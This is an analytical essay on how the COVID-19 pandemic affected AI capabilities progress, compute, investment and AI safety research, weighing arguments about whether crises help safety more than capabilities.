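About 20,000 Americans in their thirties died of COVID-19, roughly one in 2,200. A laboratory with a thousand employees of that age would probably have lost at most one of them over the more than three years of the pandemic. Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about 0.01 per cent of infected people aged 25, 0.4 per cent of those aged 55 and 15 per cent of those aged 85. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, had recorded only about 850 deaths across all ages by the end of 2021.

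COVID-19 took more people out of work through illness than through death. Gopi Shah Goda and Evan Soltas estimated in 2022 that illness from COVID-19 had reduced the American labour force by about 500,000 people, or 0.2 per cent of adults. That loss is noticeable in a whole economy, but too small to hold back a research field that was hiring quickly. AI researchers lost far more time to caring for children at home.

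This was due more to luck than to anything AI companies did, and nothing since 2022 has made it more likely to happen again. Jeffery Taubenberger and David Morens wrote in 2006 that nearly half of those who died in the 1918 influenza pandemic were between 20 and 40. A disease with that pattern would directly affect AI researchers, chip engineers and electricians.

AI research depends less on people than it did during the pandemic. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude worked alongside people on more than 90 per cent of it. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were running on the company's main research platform at any one time. In May, Claude wrote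 more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, compared with a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Illness and childcare don't keep these agents from working. If some of the staff fell ill, the others could hand more work to the agents. But Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured, so people still chose the problems and checked the results. A company that lost its few best judges of research might not be able to use its agents well, even if it had plenty of them. Agents also can't replace a failed power supply or repair a chipmaking machine.

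AI systems that do research also need chips and electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the compute for running models as a possible bottleneck, separate from labour, data, and the compute for experiments and training. In 2020, a power cut at a data centre would have stopped experiments, but researchers could still have thought, written code and planned. Now it would also stop the AI systems that do part of the research.

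### Public support and digital demand

Without government help the recession would have been much deeper, and low interest rates probably contributed to the boom in AI investment. But the pandemic initially hurt even the strongest companies. Alphabet's revenue in the second quarter of 2020 was 2 per cent lower than a year earlier, its first fall since it went public, because advertisers had cut their budgets.

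Demand for digital services reversed this within months. Zoom had about 10 million meeting participants a day in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020. In 2020, Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 30 per cent and Google's by 46 per cent, while Alphabet's total revenue grew by 13 per cent. The businesses that paid for frontier AI largely gained when people stayed indoors. A crisis of the same severity that cut off the internet, or left households too poor to attract advertisers, would have hurt those businesses instead.

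Governments may be less able to repeat the pandemic rescue. US federal debt held by the public rose from about 79 per cent of national output in 2019 to about 100 per cent in 2026. Another large relief programme is still possible, but the higher debt makes one more expensive and easier to oppose. A crisis that also raised inflation would leave central banks less free to cut interest rates.

AI companies would need the help more than in 2020, when they paid for their data centres out of profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to fund any further growth from savings or borrowing. Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported in October that the same five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to leases, buildings, power and equipment.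 Because these contracts are hard to cancel, they would keep some construction going through a short slump, but they would be a heavy burden in a long one.

Investors might also react more strongly than in 2020, because AI has become a larger part of the economy. Data centres, computing hardware and networks accounted for 1.4 per cent of US output in early 2026, twice their earlier share, by Epoch AI's count. A fall in AI investment could now deepen a recession that began for other reasons, and the recession could then reduce AI investment further.

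Demand, at least, looks strong. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) argues that even record investment is not buying enough compute to satisfy customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A crisis that kept workers at home might increase demand further, as employers turned to AI to do the work of absent staff. In 2020 a rush of new customers brought cloud companies money and took little away from research, but with chips scarce, another rush would force developers to choose between serving customers and training the next model.

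### Training runs and company budgets

A training run like GPT-3's cost roughly $5 million, little enough that Google or Microsoft had no need to cancel such projects in a recession. In 2022 *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted that spending $10 million on a run would become an ordinary operating expense, a figure that proved far too low.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it spends as much as GPT-3 cost about every 66 minutes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals include experiments and running models for customers as well as training, so they overstate the cost of any one model. A frontier developer still has to finance all of it to stay in business.

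Data centres have grown in proportion. One that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, or nearly a quarter of Alphabet's 2019 revenue. Total investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. These amounts are too large for any company to treat as a side project, and a board that wanted to protect its cash in a crisis would find AI the most obvious place to cut.

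In 2020 language models earned almost nothing, and companies funded them as research. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. After examining Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded in August that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute, but that judgement assumes normal markets. Revenue makes AI spending easier to defend than it was in 2020, but the spending is so large that it still requires money from outside investors and lenders.

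### An illustration: losing people and losing chips

A simple model shows why the shift from people to chips matters. Suppose that the pace of AI progress depends equally on labour and compute:

pace ∝ √(labour × compute)

If a crisis removes 10 per cent of labour for a year and leaves compute unchanged, the pace falls to √0.9 ≈ 0.949 of normal. Developers complete about 11.4 months of progress in 12 months, a delay of 0.6 months. Computer scientists lost roughly a tenth of their research time in the spring of 2020, so we would expect about the same delay if that loss had continued for a full year. A delay of 0.6 months is far too short to show up in compute data.

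The equal weights are an assumption, and the answer changes with them.

| What limits progress | Pace with 10% less labour | Delay after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute equally | 0.95 | 0.6 months |
| Mostly labour (weight of 0.7) | 0.93 | 0.9 months |
| Labour alone | 0.90 | 1.2 months |
| Compute alone | 1.00 | none |

The weight of 0.7 comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which bases it on labour's share of American research spending in general. It may be too high for AI, since companies like Anthropic spend more on compute than on researchers. At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, partly to keep the mathematics simple. This would mean that losing staff doesn't slow algorithmic progress at all, which can't be literally true.

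The square-root formula also assumes that each input can partly make up for a lack of the other, but evidence on this conflicts. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents two estimates from data on AI companies. In the first, researchers and compute are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they can hardly replace each other at all. If the second is right, the scarcer input limits progress, and losing some of the other does no harm until it becomes scarce too.

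Researchers at AI companies tend to see compute as the scarcer input. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five of them to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers expected compute for experiments to limit progress even with 900 times as much thinking. The sample is small, and none of the five had seen such a company.

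Losing staff would cause a shorter delay if AI kept doing its share of the work. If Claude's 26 per cent counts as 26 per cent of all labour and continues unaffected, losing 10 per cent of the human staff removes only 7.4 per cent of the total, and the delay falls from 0.6 to about 0.45 months. This overstates the benefit, because people still need to direct and check the work that Claude leads.

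If a crisis left people unharmed but stopped deliveries of new chips for six months, and the supply of new chips limited frontier training, each new record model would arrive up to six months late. Even after deliveries resumed on the old schedule, developers would stay six months behind in their chip supply. This delay is about ten times the delay from losing a tenth of the staff for a year. EleutherAI's wait for machines in 2021 was a small-scale example.

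Installed chips keep running, so little of the damage would be visible at first. If computing capacity would normally have tripled in a year, the square-root formula gives a loss of only about three-quarters of a month of progress during the six-month stop. By the end of the stop, the pace of progress would be 24 per cent below normal, and it would stay below normal until the supply caught up.

Several things could keep the delay under six months. The five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could try to rent more of the rest. In 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2023). That made up a large part of a bill of up to $15 billion a year. Developers could also train for longer on the chips they have, or move chips from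 serving customers to training. If only transport stopped and factories kept working, the backlog would arrive soon after the ports reopened.

The delay could also be longer than the shutdown. The estimate assumes that factories restart at full speed, with their staff, suppliers and plans for the next generation of chips intact. Gwern Branwen argued in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that AI can make up for delays caused by people or the economy as long as hardware keeps improving, because better chips are available when funding returns. If chipmaking itself is interrupted, those better chips won't be available. Branwen's closest precedent is the 2011 flooding in Thailand, which swamped hard drive factories. By Branwen's account, drive prices never returned to their earlier trend. A chip plant closed by a pandemic should recover better than a flooded factory because its equipment would be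 undamaged, provided its engineers came back.

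## Does the period show that a crisis helps safety more than capabilities?

The pandemic does not show whether a crisis helps safety more than capabilities. AI companies had more money and equipment in 2021 than in 2019, so the period did not test the main reason to expect safety to benefit, which is that a crisis makes both scarce. Safety research did grow faster in percentage terms than AI research as a whole, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the virus.

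### The argument from capital

In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong argued that a catastrophe might improve the odds of surviving advanced AI. The setting was a discussion of how to preserve alignment research through a disaster. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Capabilities work needs far more capital than alignment work, meaning money to invest and the chips and buildings it pays for.
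2. A severe shock destroys capital or makes it hard to obtain.
3. A shock therefore slows capabilities work more, or stops it altogether, and gives alignment researchers time to catch up.

The commenter had in mind a nuclear war or a severe pandemic that halts economic progress for decades, after which it restarts from a lower level. COVID-19 set the world economy back by about ten months of growth, so it can test the reasoning only on a much smaller scale.

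The argument also depends on alignment research surviving the shock, which the people in the discussion did not take for granted. They wanted to store copies of the research around the world and stock remote havens where researchers could keep working. The same commenter thought it important to keep the existing experts alive, because newcomers might not be able to relearn the experts' intuitions.

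### Does safety work need less capital?

The first premise is broadly right. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses tax returns to compare total spending with wages at two safety groups. For every dollar of wages, MIRI spent 60 cents on everything else and Redwood Research spent $2.30. Much of MIRI's research was mathematical and needed hardly any equipment, while Redwood ran experiments on working models. This may explain the difference, though the figures also include offices and travel.

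The contrast with capabilities work was weaker in 2020 than it is now. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year (*2020 updates and strategy*, 2020), more than outside estimates of the cost of training GPT-3. OpenAI also had to pay for staff and earlier experiments, but a small group of theorists still had a budget of the same order as that of a record training run. Frontier developers now spend vastly more, so a shortage of capital would hurt them much more than it would have then.

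A crisis that cut spending on training large models would also hold back much safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classifies the papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019 and finds 2,328 about safety. Of these, 657 are on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and 457 are on training models to behave well. Only 27 are on agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI is known for. Theorists often publish elsewhere, so the true share of theory is higher, but most of the field now studies working models. Researchers can do some of this work on small or existing models, but they would struggle to study new large ones if nobody could afford to train them.

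### Was capital scarce?

The second premise did not hold in 2020 or 2021, when private investment in AI grew and Nvidia sold far more accelerators.

The conclusion therefore went largely untested, so the period does not refute it. That would require a period in which capital became scarce and capabilities work still held up at least as well as safety work.

The pandemic weakens the assumption that a severe crisis will make capital scarce for AI. But capital remained available in a way that depended heavily on government support. One case cannot show how often governments would respond that way, and no government could sustain such support through a shock lasting decades.

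### The argument that safety would suffer first

The opposing argument is that safety work depends on a few donors, small groups and personal contact, so a crisis could damage that work before it slowed the large companies. Funding is concentrated. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports that Open Philanthropy gave 57 per cent of the roughly $111 million that went to AI safety in 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 12 per cent. MIRI relied even more heavily on Open Philanthropy in 2020, receiving $4.38 million of its roughly $6.4 million from that one funder.

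These donors did not reduce their giving when the pandemic began. MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser in December 2020, partly because it already had so much support and partly because its research plans were in flux. The boom in technology shares and cryptocurrency then made the field's main donors richer. So 2020 and 2021 did not test the fear about donors, for much the same reason that they did not test the argument from capital.

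A better test came in 2022, when interest rates rose and those assets lost value. Sempere (2022) estimates that the fortunes committed to effective altruism peaked at close to $50 billion. About half belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and disappeared when the exchange collapsed in November. Open Philanthropy later reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss. By comparison, private investment in AI fell by only 22 per cent in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's latest figures.

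The collapse also put pressure on the remaining funders. That November, in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy said it expected to raise its standard for grants aimed at the long-term future, which include AI safety, because its own capital had fallen and projects that had relied on FTX would now need money from elsewhere. Many recipients had to return FTX grants made after 11 August. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many newcomers, estimated that it was about $450,000 a month short.

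The argument from capital is based on how much money each kind of work needs, but the source of the money also matters. Safety work needed much less money, but in 2022 the wealth that funded it fell by a larger percentage than investment in AI did.

Yet safety research kept growing, and the number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled in 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021, although it had planned to roughly double the 2021 total. Donors who give away a small part of their fortune each year can keep giving after a large loss. The 2022 downturn is weak evidence about pandemics, because its main causes were rising interest rates and the failure of one company. It does suggest that losing a major donor can badly hurt particular projects without stopping the field.

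### Small groups and personal contact

The pandemic tested the field's reliance on personal contact more directly, and the results were mixed. By April 2020 many of the gatherings listed in *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar* had moved online, including CHAI's yearly workshop. CHAI (2020) reports about 150 participants, compared with 90 in 2019, 50 in 2018 and 30 in 2017. The increase of two-thirds was about the same as in earlier years. But attendance doesn't show whether people formed working relationships as easily by video, and MIRI's workshops for possible recruits stopped completely.

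MIRI's researchers may have gained from the disruption. Many of those isolating together outside Berkeley found surprisingly large benefits in the quieter setting, and MIRI reported that research felt faster, with quicker feedback and more changes of direction. They benefited partly because they kept the personal contact that other groups lost.

MIRI also gave up on its main line of research that year, but it had already reported disappointing results in December 2019, before the pandemic. Nate Soares, its executive director, was unsure whether the project failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory, and he did not mention the virus. If the new living arrangements did speed up MIRI's decisions, they may have helped it abandon a failing project sooner.

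A catastrophe could also harm safety by making countries less cautious. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that disasters make war more likely and that war encourages reckless technological races. Its main historical example is the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people to build the atomic bomb. The LessWrong commenter expected the reverse, that having fewer people and projects would ease the pressure to race. COVID-19 can't settle this disagreement because it killed too few people to reduce the number of AI projects and didn't lead to a war between the leading AI powers.

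### Which grew faster?

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in both available paper counts that cover matching years. The table converts each count's totals into average yearly growth.

| Papers counted | Period | AI safety | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles, by ETO | 2017–2022 | 33% a year | 17% a year |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 2019–2022 | 75% a year | 23% a year |
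| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 2022–2024 | 178% a year | 33% a year |

ETO's definition of safety is very broad, and the conference count starts from only nine papers. With three more papers in 2019, safety would have grown by 59 per cent a year to 2022 instead of 75, but it would still have been well ahead.

Staff numbers are less favourable to safety. Benjamin Todd's estimates imply that the number of technical safety researchers grew by 27 per cent a year from 2017 to 2022. OpenAI's total staff grew by about 46 per cent a year between early 2020 and January 2023. The periods differ, and OpenAI's staff included some safety researchers, but the company probably grew faster than the safety field.

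A small field can also grow much faster in percentage terms while falling further behind in absolute terms. The conference counts show how.

| | 2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 9 | 48 | +433% |
| Other papers | 2,692 | 4,950 | +84% |
| Other papers per safety paper | 299 | 103 | −66% |
| Other papers minus safety papers | 2,683 | 4,902 | +83% |

Between 2019 and 2022 the yearly number of safety papers rose by 39 and the yearly number of other papers by 2,258, or about 58 for each extra safety paper. In general, if the larger field has C papers and grows at rate c, and the smaller has S papers and grows at rate s, the absolute gap widens whenever

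C × c > S × s, which is the same as s ÷ c < C ÷ S.

In 2019 C ÷ S was 299, so safety would have had to grow 299 times as fast as everything else to keep the absolute gap from widening. It grew about five times as fast. The gap in money was even larger. Safety funding rose by about $13 million a year on average, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, while private investment in AI rose by about $44 billion a year between 2019 and 2021.

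The ratio is probably more useful than the gap for judging whether safety is catching up. Safety researchers need to solve certain problems before AI becomes dangerous, which does not require matching the rest of the field paper for paper. Nobody knows how many papers or people it will take. The other papers are also a poor measure of capabilities work, because they include research on fairness and reliability, as well as much that has no effect on frontier models.

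### Why the pandemic can't take the credit

We can't attribute either safety's faster percentage growth or the widening absolute gap to the pandemic. To attribute the faster growth to the pandemic, we would have to show that safety's lead in growth was larger than it would have been in normal times, but the conference series starts in 2019, too late to establish a normal rate.

The yearly figures also show no consistent pattern. Safety papers nearly tripled in 2020 while all papers rose by 36 per cent, but researchers had submitted many of those papers before the lockdowns. In 2021, when delayed effects should have started to appear, safety papers rose by 19 per cent and all papers by 27 per cent. Safety papers grew faster again in 2022. Whether the pandemic seems to have helped or harmed safety therefore depends on the year chosen. The apparent setback in 2021 amounts to two papers, since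 safety would have had 33 instead of 31 if it had kept its 2020 share.

Other causes explain the growth of AI safety better than the pandemic does. Funding for the field had been roughly doubling each year before the pandemic, and GPT-3 gave researchers something new to study. Safety also grew faster than the rest of AI in percentage terms, but by a much wider margin after the pandemic than during it. The absolute gap between them still widened because the rest of AI was already much bigger.

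### Can developers make up lost time?

Even if a crisis does slow capabilities, safety gains little if developers soon catch up. Gwern Branwen argues in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that developers can recover from delays in getting people or money as long as hardware keeps improving.

Suppose that frontier progress stops for 12 months, then runs at one and a half times its normal pace until it is back on its old path, which takes another 24 months. The table shows how this would affect milestones originally due at different times after the start of the crisis.

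| Originally due | Reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 16 | 10 months |
| Month 24 | Month 28 | 4 months |
| Month 36 | Month 36 | None |

The speeds are invented, but the pattern holds for any full recovery. Safety researchers gain most of a year if dangerous AI was due during the crisis or soon afterwards, and nothing if it was due three years later. In the second case they could even end up worse off, because developers would fit 36 months of progress into 24, leaving researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrived.

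Training compute from 2020 to 2023 is consistent with Branwen's view, but also with no delay at all. If there was a delay, any extra time it gave safety researchers was probably gone by 2023, before the field's fastest growth.

Lost time may be harder to recover in safety work than in capabilities work. Groups can save unspent money, as CHAI did, but experienced researchers were scarce and took more than a year to train. A cancelled workshop could have kept someone from ever entering the field, and better chips would not make up for that loss. A short crisis that delayed both kinds of work equally could therefore leave safety worse off. This is an inference from how the two fields work, and nobody has measured it.

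A shock lasting decades would be different because hardware would stop improving too. Branwen thought a war over Taiwan could set chips back by at least several years, since it might destroy the factories along with the specialist firms and practical knowledge around them. Such destruction could give safety researchers lasting extra time if they and their work survived. The argument from capital is therefore strongest for long, destructive catastrophes, which are the kind least like COVID-19.

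### Accidental and deliberate slowdowns

A crisis slows AI by accident, but governments, companies or researchers could also slow it deliberately. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI had dismissed this option too quickly. Grace's definition of slowing dangerous AI includes a general slowdown, as when funding falls. It also includes moving people and money from riskier projects to safer ones, and halting some kinds of work until people are strongly confident that the work is safe.

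A crisis can slow AI work in general, but someone has to decide to move resources to safer projects or halt only the riskiest work. A government could limit large training runs while leaving safety research alone and even funding more of it, whereas lockdowns closed the offices of safety and capabilities researchers alike. A government could also limit the supply of chips, one of the measures Grace lists, which would make it harder for developers to catch up later.

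Time gained by choosing to slow AI is probably also worth more than time gained through a crisis. Grace thinks even a year or two could help, because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve and the public might change its mind, which Grace notes happened quickly in February 2020. During a crisis, though, some researchers are ill or looking after children, and governments have more urgent problems than AI policy.

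No major government was trying to slow AI during the pandemic, so AI's resilience in that period doesn't show that a deliberate slowdown would fail. Governments supported the economy, and some exempted data centres and chip factories from closure orders. A deliberate slowdown would restrict some of what these policies protected. The pandemic did show that governments can stop large parts of the economy within weeks when they see an immediate danger, but not that they would do so for a danger that many people doubt.

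The pandemic offers some evidence on how well blunt restrictions work. Grace expects that even poorly aimed efforts to slow activity around AI would slow AI itself, because obstructing something takes less understanding than making it run well. Lockdowns, which were very blunt restrictions, put self-driving road tests roughly a year behind trend but had no comparable effect on language models, whose developers could work from home. A restriction can fail to slow frontier AI if it doesn't affect something developers need, although rules written for AI would presumably be better aimed than stay-at-home orders.

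The pandemic provides little evidence about one of the main objections to a deliberate slowdown. Grace attributes this objection to the writer Scott Alexander, whose worry is that safety advocates would mostly slow down American companies and the most careful developers, letting others get ahead. COVID-19 reached all the leading companies within weeks without any agreement, whereas a deliberate slowdown would need cooperation, or at least similar choices by many governments and companies.

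For a crisis to help safety more than capabilities, institutions would also need to act on warnings. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that most Western governments had wasted at least a month's warning of COVID-19, so the response to advanced AI might also come too late, even if progress were gradual and gave plenty of warning signs. In a later review, she saw some improvement, as the reaction to the Omicron variant was generally faster.
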